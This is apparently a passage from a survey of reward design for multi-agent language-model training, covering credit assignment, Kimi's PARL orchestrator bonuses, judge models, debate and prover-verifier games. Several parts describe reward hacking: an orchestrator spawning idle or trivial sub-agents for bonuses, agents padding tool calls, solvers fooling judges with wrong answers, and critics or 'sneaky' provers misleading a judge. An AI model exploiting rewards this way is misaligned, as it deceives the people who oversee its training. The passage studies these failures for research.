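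The agents' opinions can never turn a wrong answer into a good one, but they can have a large effect on training despite the factor of 0.2, because when every attempt in a group is right, the rewards differ only by these small bonuses. A method like GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns the small differences into full-sized advantages. With OLMo 3 7B, SEPO matched the shared reward on MATH500, scored 2.5 points higher on AMC23 and scored 1.4 points lower on MinervaMath.

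### Giving credit to a single message

Leaving out a whole agent does not show which of its messages helped. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer test called C3. It goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message, has the agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the job from each one. A message's credit is the average result after it minus the average result after the alternatives.

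With two agents, C3 samples two plans from the first agent and four solutions to each plan from the second. If one plan leads to three correct solutions and the other to only one, the plans get credits of +0.5 and −0.5 respectively. C3 can compare the four solutions to each plan in the same way. The sampling takes 10 messages in total, whereas eight separate attempts by the pair would take 16.

Chen and colleagues argue that this measures something CCPO misses. Removing an agent changes what its teammates read, so the result reflects the value of having the agent there at all. That shifts the credit for every message the agent might have sent at that point by the same amount. The shift doesn't change how those messages rank, but it can make comparisons between agents misleading, even with more attempts.

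Using four continuations per message, C3's rankings of alternative messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a more careful ranking based on 16. The correlation between two of the careful rankings was only slightly higher, at 0.73. For a critic trained on the same data, the correlation with the careful ranking was 0.29. This is a good reason to rerun the conversation when possible instead of relying on a model's prediction of what would have happened.

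C3 showed the clearest gain from crediting agents individually in training. A pair trained with C3 solved 82.8% of MATH500 problems, averaged over five training runs, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO, the joint-reward method used for the coding pairs in the previous section, and 69.3% for a central critic. All three methods had eight attempts per problem. The gain was much smaller on other tests, and C3 and the joint reward tied at 93.4% on GSM8K, a school mathematics set. These tests limited each reply to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one trained model per method, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of 2.3 points over four tests, compared with 1.2 for the critic. The joint-reward run became unstable late in training.

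C3 works less well in long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the continuations into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the opening messages the same way. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It fell mainly because the first message in the ten-agent chain had little effect on the final answer, so there was hardly anything to rank. The number of agents isn't the only factor, since a four-turn workflow had a correlation of 0.46 and a three-agent chain had 0.16.

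C3 is also limited by how much computation it needs. Zhang notes in the survey of orchestration methods that this grows with the length of the record and the number of messages. A team with eight attempts to spread evenly over five decisions cannot test two alternatives for each. The method also requires a record of everything that affects the later agents. If an agent has already sent an email or changed a live website, restoring the text of the conversation does not undo it.

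### Planners and their workers

The planner and workers described at the start of this section were part of a test of a method called SHARP. Its reward has three parts:

reward = 0.9 × team result + 0.9 × agent's own credit + 0.1 × share of valid tool calls

In SHARP, a worker's credit is the team's result minus the team's result with that worker's output hidden. This is a difference reward, although the "S" in SHARP stands for Shapley. In the earlier example, it would give rewards of 0.7 and 0.3. The planner's credit is based on the average credit of its workers, with harmful workers counted as zero. That part of the reward therefore does not penalise the planner for a harmful worker, though the team result may.

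*Who Deserves the Reward?* reports an average score of 32.6% on four question-answering tests for a system that adds individual credit to a shared reward, against 30.8% for a similar system with only the shared reward. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, the score rose from 47.0% to 50.8%. Giving individual credit only to the planner raised the score to 47.6%, and giving it only to the workers raised the score to 48.0%, so most of the gain appeared only when both received it. The share of useful workers rose from 11.0% to 13.0% and the share of harmful ones fell from 5.5% to 4.4%, but most workers still made no difference.

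Adding credit for each agent's contribution nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team then used about 9% fewer tokens per question, so with enough use, the savings could offset the extra training.

One of the "harmful" workers shows how this kind of credit can go wrong. The team was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker found that Thomas Jefferson was governor and correctly pointed out that formal parties did not yet exist. The team answered accordingly and was marked wrong. Without the worker, the planner guessed "Democratic-Republican", which matched the answer key. SHARP accurately measured the worker's effect on the score, but that credit would have trained the model to avoid good research.

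### Improving the baseline instead

Some of the trouble with shared rewards may come from how training processes them. Suppose a writer and a checker make four attempts at a problem, and three succeed, for an average reward of 0.75. The checker speaks once in each successful attempt but five times in the failed one, so the average reward across its eight messages is only 0.375. GRPO compares every message with the 0.75 average. Each message from a success gets about +0.58 and each from the failure about −1.73, which discourages the checker's messages on average.

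Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, keep the shared reward but compare each agent's messages with that agent's own average. The checker's messages then get about +1.29 and −0.77, and these balance out. They also show that the usual baseline can inflate an agent's training updates. The typical squared size of an update grows by a factor of about

(variance of the agent's rewards + (agent's average − group average)²) ÷ variance of the group's rewards

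In this example the factor is 2. With an agent's own average and standard deviation, it is always 1.

This change improved average accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on search tasks, and removed most of the sudden jumps in the size of the updates. It needs no extra attempts and does not estimate each agent's contribution. A method that assigns individual credit should therefore have to beat a shared reward with this correction, not just ordinary GRPO.

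A critic can also help without dividing the reward between agents. In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict, after each turn, the team's eventual reward. If the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.7 during a turn, every agent gets +0.3 for that turn. This separates good turns from bad ones, but agents that act at the same time still get the same credit.

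CoLLM-CC has one central critic that reads every agent's history, while CoLLM-DC gives each agent a critic that reads only that agent's history. The two did about equally well on short writing tasks with frequent rewards. On coding tasks with few rewards and on long Minecraft tasks, the central critic did better and the separate critics failed to settle on good predictions. Prediction is harder for a separate critic because the other agents keep changing during training and it has no access to what they are doing.

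### Feedback in words and rewards for listening

A numerical score measures how well an agent did but doesn't show what to change. In *LangMARL*, Yao, Da and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the full record of each attempt and describe how each agent had helped or hurt the team. Other models used those comments to revise each agent's written instructions, leaving its weights unchanged.

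The tests used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old models. On the coding test HumanEval, the method scored 73.2%, against 70.1% for the best alternative. In a game in which 20 agents push a ball together, it scored 22.9 points against 14.3. When Yao and colleagues replaced the individual comments with a single shared reward, performance dropped clearly in both games they used. But nobody reran the attempts to check whether the comments were right about which agent had caused a failure.

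An agent can also earn a reward for improving after it reads another agent's answer. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this reward to train a rule for choosing whom to consult. The reward is the average of the agent's new score and its improvement. An agent whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.8 earns (0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.6, while an agent whose score stays at 0.8 earns (0.8 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.4.

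Agents left to choose whom to consult often settled on one agent too early. In one test, GPT-5 consulted a much weaker model in 294 of 297 interactions. The trained rule spread its choices more widely and led to better answers. However, the training rewards only the choice of whom to ask, not the agent that gave the useful answer, so it would not teach agents to give better help.

### Can comparing whole teams do the same job?

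Defenders of the shared reward can reply that comparing many teams on the same problem already assigns credit (see the previous section). Liu and colleagues prove that training every agent on the team's sampled results gives each one the right update on average. Individual credit can reduce the number of attempts needed, but the average update is already right without it.

Crediting agents individually can also make cooperation collapse, as happened in the two-player cooking game from the first section when only one chef received credit for a step that both had made possible. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* notes that this problem applies only to agents with separate rewards. If all the agents learn from the team's total, it does not matter how a designer splits the credit.

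Comparing sampled team results may take many attempts, which weakens this argument. Liu and colleagues found that this method worked about as well as a central critic on short tasks with frequent rewards, but needed far more samples on long tasks or tasks with few rewards. Sampling several joint replies at every turn and continuing from each of them can reduce the noise, but the number of replies grows quickly. With two agents and four samples per turn, a one-turn task takes 8 replies and a five-turn task takes 2,728. Sampling complete attempts takes much less compute, but the results are noisier.

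The experiments so far do not establish how much individual credit helps. C3 beat a joint reward with the same number of attempts, but only in a team of two and mainly on one test. CCPO and SHARP used more computation than the shared-reward methods they were compared with. A fairer test would give the shared-reward team that computation as extra attempts and use each agent's own baseline, as Feng and colleagues do. None of these papers reports that comparison.

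## The case for rewarding how the work is organised

A reward for the team's result, whether shared or divided, can only reinforce behaviour the agents have already tried. If an orchestrator does all the work itself in every attempt, the rewards do not show whether delegating would have gone better. If it starts a sub-agent in 1% of its attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain any delegation.

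Those few examples may also discourage delegation, since a model that has never briefed a helper will probably do it badly. If it solves 50% of problems alone and 30% when it delegates, training makes it delegate less, even if practice could have raised the 30% to 80%. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses the term "serial collapse" for this outcome, in which the orchestrator ends up working as a single agent.

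Some developers therefore add rewards for starting sub-agents, completing subtasks, using tools properly or finishing on time. Avalon-M1's penalty for unfilled specialist places served the same purpose.

### Training only the orchestrator

Kimi K2.5's orchestrator decides for itself how many sub-agents to start and what each should do. It might create a physics researcher and a fact checker for one question and a different group for the next. Kimi's launch post gives an upper limit of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

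Moonshot's training method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on earlier versions of the model with frozen weights, and training treats their replies as information the orchestrator received, much like a web page. Moonshot began with small sub-agents to save computation and later moved to larger ones.

Freezing the sub-agents avoids much of the credit problem from the previous section, because there is no need to work out which of them contributed to the result. *Kimi K2.5* also cites unstable training as a reason for freezing them. But frozen sub-agents cannot learn to write more useful reports, so the orchestrator has to learn to work with them as they are.

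The orchestrator's reward is:

reward = r_perf + λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish

The first term, r_perf, measures the success and quality of the final result. The second, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, which counters serial collapse. On its own, it would encourage what *Kimi K2.5* calls "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The third term, r_finish, therefore rewards the orchestrator for subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training so that the finished model is optimised for the task result alone.

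### How useless sub-agents can win

*Kimi K2.5* does not give the values of this reward's weights, the schedule for reducing them or exact formulas for the two bonuses, so the numbers below are invented to show how the terms interact. A correct result earns 1, each sub-agent earns 0.1, and the finishing bonus is 1 if all subtasks are completed and 0 if none are.

| What the orchestrator does | Result and parallel bonus | Finishing bonus added | Both bonuses halved | Both bonuses removed |
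|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Solves it with 4 useful sub-agents | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Fails, with 20 sub-agents that finish nothing | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fails, with 20 sub-agents that finish trivial subtasks | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

With only the parallel bonus, starting 20 idle sub-agents earns more than solving the task. Adding the finishing bonus makes the useful team earn more than the idle one, but the orchestrator can get around this by giving each sub-agent a trivial task, such as replying "OK". Trivial tasks earn more than useful work until the bonuses fall below 62.5% of their starting size, and they earn nothing once the bonuses reach zero.

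At that point the useful team and the lone agent also earn the same reward, so something else has to favour delegation. Moonshot does this partly by choosing tasks that a single agent would struggle to complete within its limits on steps and tool calls. Some require searching many independent sources, and others involve very long documents or many downloads. The prompts do not tell the orchestrator to delegate.

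Moonshot also measures those limits in a way that favours parallel work. It counts critical steps, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus, at each stage, the steps of the slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose a job needs 40 searches, each taking one step. A single agent takes 40 steps. An orchestrator that spends one step starting four sub-agents, which then do ten searches each in parallel, takes 1 + 10 = 11 steps. If it gives one sub-agent 31 searches and the others three each, the job takes 1 + 31 = 32 steps. Extra subtasks help only if they shorten this longest chain of steps, as Kimi's launch post explains.

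Extra subtasks don't add critical steps either, provided they finish before the slowest one. A hundred sub-agents that take ten steps each would also count as 11 critical steps, though they do 1,000 steps of work. The limit rewards speed, but a customer who pays per token may care more about the total work.

### What the Kimi results show

The trained orchestrator and its sub-agents, which Moonshot calls Agent Swarm, did better than a single copy of Kimi K2.5 on all three tests that Moonshot chose for the comparison:

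| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference time, while the swarm's grew from about 0.6 to 1.6 times.

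Speed is a stronger argument for the swarm than its accuracy gain on BrowseComp. A single agent can run out of context during a long search, whereas each sub-agent has its own context and returns only the relevant findings. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its old history, its score rose to 74.9%, which closed most of the gap. The launch post for K3 (Kimi, 2026) reports that this newer and much larger model has since passed the swarm without any helpers, scoring 90.4% with a context of a million tokens. Moonshot's own test adds little to the case for accuracy because its tasks were designed to reward parallel work.

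These comparisons also do not isolate the effect of the two bonuses, because Moonshot compared the swarm with single agents and not with a swarm trained on the same tasks with r_perf alone. During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. If parallel work kept rising after the bonuses had faded, that would be good evidence that the orchestrator had learned to use it because it helped with the task itself, but nobody outside Moonshot can check this without the schedule for fading them out.

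Independent tests suggest that Kimi K2.5 learned to start sub-agents better than it learned to save time with them. *SwarmBench* (2026) measures how many sub-agents an orchestrator runs at once and how much time this saves compared with doing the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. This would be expected if the parallel bonus had a lasting effect on Kimi K2.5. But Qwen3.5 also ran far more sub-agents than most models, and *SwarmBench* attributes both models' high numbers to how readily they respond to prompts about parallel work, so the results don't prove that the bonus was the cause.

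### Later versions of Kimi

Moonshot appears to have used the same training method for Kimi K2.6, which raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page, describes a trained orchestrator with frozen sub-agents and a reward with the same three parts: the quality of the result, "true parallelism" and the share of subtasks completed. It describes serial collapse slightly differently, as handing everything to one sub-agent. Another help page, Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, compares this setup to a football team in which only the coach is trained.

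There is less evidence for K3. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page that directs users to a "K3 Swarm" model, still names PARL as the training method but does not list the parts of the reward. The launch post mentions an analysis of gravitational waves by more than 20 parallel sub-agents, but no reward for organising them. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions neither Agent Swarm nor PARL. Moonshot may have changed the weights or the bonuses without saying so in these sources.

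Other companies disclose less. Zhang notes that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can run several agents in parallel, but public documents don't show whether either company trains its models to coordinate them. Zhang divides the orchestrator's job into deciding when to start agents, which agents to give work to, how to communicate, how to merge the results and when to stop. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no published reinforcement learning method that explicitly trained the decision to stop.

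### Rewards for roles, steps and tool calls

Developers can also reward agents for doing a particular part of the job well. Zhang's collection includes MALT, MarsRL and MATPO, which take different approaches to training models in distinct roles.

MALT uses a generator that drafts an answer, a verifier that criticises it and a refiner that writes the final version. It samples several outputs at each stage, so one draft leads to several criticisms and each criticism to several final answers. It scores each draft or criticism by the share of the resulting final answers that are correct. If a criticism leads to three final answers and two are correct, it scores about 0.67. MALT can therefore score each step without the kind of separate judge model that the next section covers.

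MarsRL similarly divides the work among a solver, a verifier and a corrector, but gives each role its own reward. Suppose the solver makes a mistake, the verifier spots it and the corrector fails to fix it. A shared reward would give all three agents 0. In MarsRL the verifier still gets a reward, because its verdict was right. This is fairer to the verifier, but the verifier can score well even when the team fails.

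MATPO uses one model as both planner and worker, with a different prompt for each role. The reward for both roles depends on the final answer, so the workers learn from the planner's success. Unlike Moonshot's approach, MATPO trains the agents that carry out the subtasks, which leaves the problem of working out how much credit each agent deserves for the final answer.

Tool rewards are simpler to compute but easy to exploit. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and every successful search earns 0.05. An agent that answers correctly after three searches gets 1.15, while one that makes 25 pointless searches and answers wrongly gets 1.25. SHARP, the planner-and-worker method from the previous section, limits this problem by rewarding the share of valid tool calls with a weight of only 0.1. But an agent with one valid call and one failed call can still add eight easy searches to raise its share from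 50% to 90% and earn another 0.04.

### Can a developer take the bonuses away again?

However, each of these rewards gives the agents something else to exploit, as both of Moonshot's bonuses do in the example above. The hand-set weights are also hard to get right, because a weight large enough to make a model delegate may let it earn more reward by delegating than by solving the task.

Moonshot replies that the bonuses are temporary. They only have to make the orchestrator try delegation often enough to learn from the task reward when delegation helps. The temporary bonuses are PARL's main advantage over a permanent bonus for activity. The reply is good, but it depends on two conditions.

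The orchestrator must still be solving some tasks when the bonuses end. If it has learned to start useless sub-agents in every attempt, all eight attempts at a problem will earn 0 once the bonus weights reach zero, and training will have no reward signal to correct this behaviour. The bonuses must therefore stay small enough, or fade early enough, to preserve useful behaviour.

The training formula also has to let the bonuses fade. GRPO does not, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small differences, as with SEPO's bonuses in the previous section. If one of two correct attempts gets a bonus of 0.1 and the other gets none, their advantages are +1 and −1. They are still +1 and −1 if the bonus shrinks to 0.001, so among attempts with the same task result the bonus keeps its full effect until it is exactly zero. The formula in *Kimi K2.5* subtracts the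 average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the two advantages would shrink in proportion to the bonus, from ±0.05 to ±0.0005.

Fading out a reward works for a habit that eventually improves results on its own, but a model has little reason to save tokens once the reward no longer depends on how many it uses. For token use, *Kimi K2.5* describes a different schedule called Toggle, which switches a limit on and off throughout training. While the limit is on, a correct answer earns its reward only if it fits within a token budget based on the lengths of the model's own correct answers. Toggle waives the limit on problems that the model does not yet solve often enough. While the limit is off, the model can write longer answers without losing reward.

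Moonshot introduced the switching because models trained under a constant limit learned to cut their reasoning short and could not make good use of extra tokens on harder problems. Toggle shortened the outputs of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, by 25–30% with almost no loss of accuracy. That test used a single model, and a swarm would need a budget that also covers its sub-agents' tokens.

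## The case for letting a judge score the agents

Most of the rewards described so far depend on a result that a program can check, but many tasks have no such result. Two agents negotiating a rent can reach many acceptable deals, and good advice can take many forms. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys agents that look up sources and write reports. A grader can check a short factual answer against an answer key, but grading a long report means judging whether its facts are right, whether the citations support them and whether it covers the key points.

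A judge can score every attempt in a training run, which would be slow and expensive for people to do. Developers can also adapt it to a new kind of task by rewriting its instructions, whereas a new automatic check takes programming. The main objection is that agents may learn to get high scores from the judge without doing the job well, which a later section covers.

### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge is an existing model given a written rubric, which lists qualities and a scale for each. The judge reads the task, the rubric and the record of what the agents did, then returns a score for each quality. A program combines the scores into a reward. In Sotopia, a simulated social world, the rubric covers whether a character reached its goal, was believable, learned something, maintained the relationship, kept its secrets, followed social rules and gained materially.

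A judge may give different verdicts on the same work. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, therefore asked their judge eight times whether a solution was correct and used the share of "yes" votes as the reward, so six "yes" votes gave 0.75.

To build a reward model, developers collect many outputs, get scores for them from people or a stronger model, and train the reward model to predict those scores. The reward model can be small and need little compute, and it can learn to score qualities that are hard to describe in a rubric. But it also learns the labellers' mistakes, and it may score outputs inaccurately when they are unlike those in its training data.

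Other judges compare two outputs and give the better one a reward of 1 and the other 0. With more than two outputs, each one's reward can be the share of its comparisons that it wins. If four reports are each compared with the other three and win three, two, one and none of their comparisons, they earn 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. These rewards measure only relative quality, so four terrible reports could earn the same rewards as four good ones.

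Choosing between two outputs often seems easier than scoring one. Kenton and colleagues expected comparison to make their judge harder to fool, since a correct solution might make the flaws in a wrong one easier to see. But their model learned to fool the comparing judge faster than a judge that scored one solution at a time, because the comparing judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

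### From one score to a reward for every turn

A score for a whole conversation doesn't show which turns helped. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, had a language model divide it up. Their conversations take place in Sotopia, where two characters each have a private goal. One might want to buy a chair cheaply while the other wants the full price. The method works as follows:

1. A GPT model plays both characters until the conversation ends.
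2. A judge scores how well a character reached its goal, on a scale that goes up to 10.
3. A language model reads the whole conversation and rates how much each of that character's turns contributed, from 0 to 1.
4. The turn's reward is the goal score multiplied by this rating.

If the goal score is 9, a turn rated 1 earns 9 and a turn rated 0.5 earns 4.5. If the goal score is 2, the same ratings earn 2 and 1. Yu and colleagues calculated rewards in the same way for the relationship between the characters and for what the speaker learned, then rescaled each of the three rewards to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them.

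The rescaling subtracts the lowest reward and divides by the gap between the lowest and the highest. The formula leaves unclear which turns the lowest and highest rewards come from. If they come from a single conversation, the goal score cancels out, and the best turn of a failed negotiation gets the same reward as the best turn of a successful one.

These labels depend on how the conversation ended, which an agent cannot know partway through. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model to predict a turn's label from the conversation so far. They then trained an agent of the same size with GRPO. The agent writes several possible replies at one point in a conversation, and the reward model scores each one, so the conversation does not have to be continued to its end for every reply.

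The agent had first learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. The table gives its goal scores on 14 difficult scenarios, with the imitation-trained model as its partner:

| How each turn earned its reward | Goal score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, imitation only | 6.76 |
| Every turn gets the whole conversation's score | 5.61 |
| One chosen turn gets the whole score | 6.64 |
| Turns get shares that add up to the score | 6.74 |
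| Each turn gets its own rating × the score | 7.21 |
| The same, averaged over goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

Giving every turn the same score made the agent worse than it was before reinforcement learning. The final agent also scored higher when the labelling model could read the whole conversation (7.81) than when it could read only up to the turn it was labelling (6.69). With GPT-4o as its partner, the agent trained on all three qualities scored 7.17, slightly above GPT-4o's 6.97.

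GPT-4o was also the judge in these tests. Yu and colleagues argue that the agent had not simply learned what GPT-4o rates highly, because the gains held with five different judges and five different partners. Their human ratings only partly support this. Switching from an older training method to the goal reward alone raised both GPT-4o's rating of the agent and the human rating by almost 0.4. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards then raised GPT-4o's rating by another 0.60 but the human rating by only 0.09, from 5.80 to 5.89.

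The turn ratings are also opinions about what effect each turn had. Different language models gave similar ratings, with correlations above 0.7, but they could share the same mistakes. Replaying the conversation with a different reply, as C3 does for mathematics, would better test whether a turn helped.

### Combining a judge with a check

A developer does not have to choose between a judge and a fixed check. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MARTI*, built a training framework for teams of language models that accepts rewards from either. It can also adjust an agent's reward according to how that agent did in earlier turns:

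reward = R + α × adjustment

Here R is the score for the current turn, Q is the agent's average score in earlier turns, and α sets the size of the adjustment. In "margin" mode the adjustment is R − Q, which rewards improvement. In "quality" mode it is QR − (1 − Q)(1 − R), which rewards staying right and penalises staying wrong:

| Earlier turns | This turn | Margin mode | Quality mode |
|---|---|---|---|
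| Right | Right | 0 | +1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

In discussions between two agents, this kind of adjustment raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 36.6% to 45.6%, but the scores in that experiment came from an answer check. The judge appears only in a small demonstration, in which a 1-billion-parameter model debated an 8-billion-parameter one and was rewarded with its win rate, as judged by a third model. Zhang and colleagues did not compare that reward with any other, so *MARTI* is better evidence that a framework can handle both reward sources than that a judge improves a team.

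Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, did test what a judge adds to an answer check, though with a single agent that uses search, code and other tools. Their reward model, Agent-RRM, reads the agent's attempt without seeing the right answer. It writes out its reasoning, then a critique of the attempt's flaws, then a score from 0 to 1. The training reward is:

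reward = answer check + 0.3 × Agent-RRM's score

If a correct answer earns 1 from the check, a wrong answer with perfect reasoning earns 0.3, so it can never outscore a correct one. When every attempt at a question is wrong, only the judge's scores differ, and GRPO magnifies those differences as it does small bonuses. The agent can therefore learn from questions it cannot yet solve, but only the judge's scores determine what it learns from them.

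Agent-RRM's critiques can help in training as well. In one version, the agent reads the critique and tries again, and training compares the first and second attempts together. The finished agent works without critiques. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Answer check only | With the judge's score | With score and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 34.0 | 36.9 | 43.7 |
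| Bamboogle (multi-step questions) | 61.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 |
| xbench (web research) | 32.0 | 41.0 | 43.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.5 | 94.1 | 95.1 |

The judge helped most on tasks that take many steps, where a score of only right or wrong leaves out the most information. Some of the gain in the last column may come from the second attempts themselves, which gave the agent more to learn from on each question. When Fan and colleagues varied the judge's weight on two tests, accuracy was highest with weights between 0.2 and 0.4 and fell slightly at 0.5.

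### Paying a second model to find mistakes

A judge may miss an error that a stronger model could point out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models through debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge and each earns reward when the judge sides with it. In Kenton and colleagues' version, one model solves a problem and the other criticises the solution. If r is the share of the judge's votes that accept the solution, the payoffs are:

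solver's reward = r  critic's reward = 1 − r

The critic therefore gains from exposing a real error, and the solver's best defence is to avoid making one. Suppose that without a critic the judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 70% of wrong ones. Being right then raises the solver's chance of acceptance by only 10 percentage points, and the solver may gain more by learning to sound convincing. If the critic's objections cut the acceptance rate for wrong solutions to 30% and leave the rate for correct ones at 80%, being right raises that chance by 50 points.

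Debate could in theory work even when the judge can't follow the whole argument. The debaters break a claim into smaller claims, pick one they disagree about, and break that down in the same way until they reach something the judge can check directly. A false claim must rest on at least one false smaller claim or a faulty step, and an honest opponent can direct the debate to it. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) cites a proof that, with perfect play, this lets a judge with limited time settle problems believed to be far too hard for it to solve alone.

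Real debaters do not play perfectly. Guan and Hou also describe obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a claim so that the flaw lies in a piece too hard for anyone to refute. The honest opponent may know something is wrong but be unable to find it. Debate also fails if the judge believes false objections as readily as true ones.

### Training models to debate

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported an early positive result. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model defended different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its answer, so training the debaters required no answer key. If one debater received 0.7, the other received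 0.3.

As the debaters got better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Arnesen and colleagues found no such trend for a "consultant", a model trained to persuade the judge with no opponent. But when the judge read one consultant's case for each answer side by side, most of debate's lead in accuracy disappeared. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from hearing both sides, and less from the debaters' replies to each other. The debaters also knew more than the judge because they had the story, which is an easier situation than one where they are more capable than the judge.

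Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested that harder situation. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. One model learned both to solve and to criticise. The answer key measured accuracy but had no part in the debate reward. These are the best accuracies on problems not used in training:

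| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The judge could solve only 66.7% of these problems itself, so a weaker model trained a stronger one. Adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The difference is small, about 2 points, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate its certainty because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

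Later in training, accuracy with the judge alone fell from its peak as the solver learned to win approval for wrong answers. Adding the critic kept accuracy near its peak. This is the more useful result because a developer who needs a judge usually has no answer key to show when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver. It also needed a word limit on the critic's objections, because in early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, though a short limit may leave no room to explain a subtle error. In another team's experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, solutions also became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

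Instructions had less effect than the reward. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but after training these critics attacked nearly everything, like critics told to find fault. In other runs they told the solver to give wrong answers. The solver soon learned to ignore this instruction, and its accuracy rose to about the usual peak.

### When a critic helps the judge

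A critic is useful only if it can show the judge something the judge would otherwise miss. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helped weaker judges label stronger models' code and logic solutions as right or wrong, compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the solution. They did not train any models. In three of five pairings, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge, the critic raised a balanced measure of accuracy by 7 to 16 points.

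In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Before paying for a training run, a developer can measure whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims. But there were only five pairings, and the critic helped the most capable models, so overall ability could explain the result instead of these two conditions.

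Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Accepting a wrong solution harms training more than rejecting a good one, because it rewards the model for flawed work, while rejecting a good solution only withholds a reward.

Kenton and colleagues' results fit the idea that the judge can be the bottleneck. When they used the answer key to train a critic on its own, it learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn to convince the judge. The kind of judge may matter too. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people benefit from debates in a way weaker models do not.

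More rounds of argument do not always help. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals with no measurable loss, and Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit from a rebuttal with their normal judge. The rebuttal did help when they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to under fifty words. A solver trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

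### Training a solver to convince a weaker checker

Debate training usually leaves the judge unchanged, but prover-verifier training also trains the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems and a smaller one, the verifier, to estimate whether they were correct. The prover earned reward for convincing solutions, which had to be correct when it played the "helpful" role and wrong when it played the "sneaky" role.

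Their theory requires that a solution which fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, and that among fitting solutions the more convincing one earns more. One simple rule that meets both conditions pays 1 plus the verifier's score for a fitting solution and 0 for any other:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Helpful prover earns | Sneaky prover earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
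| Correct but hard to follow | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
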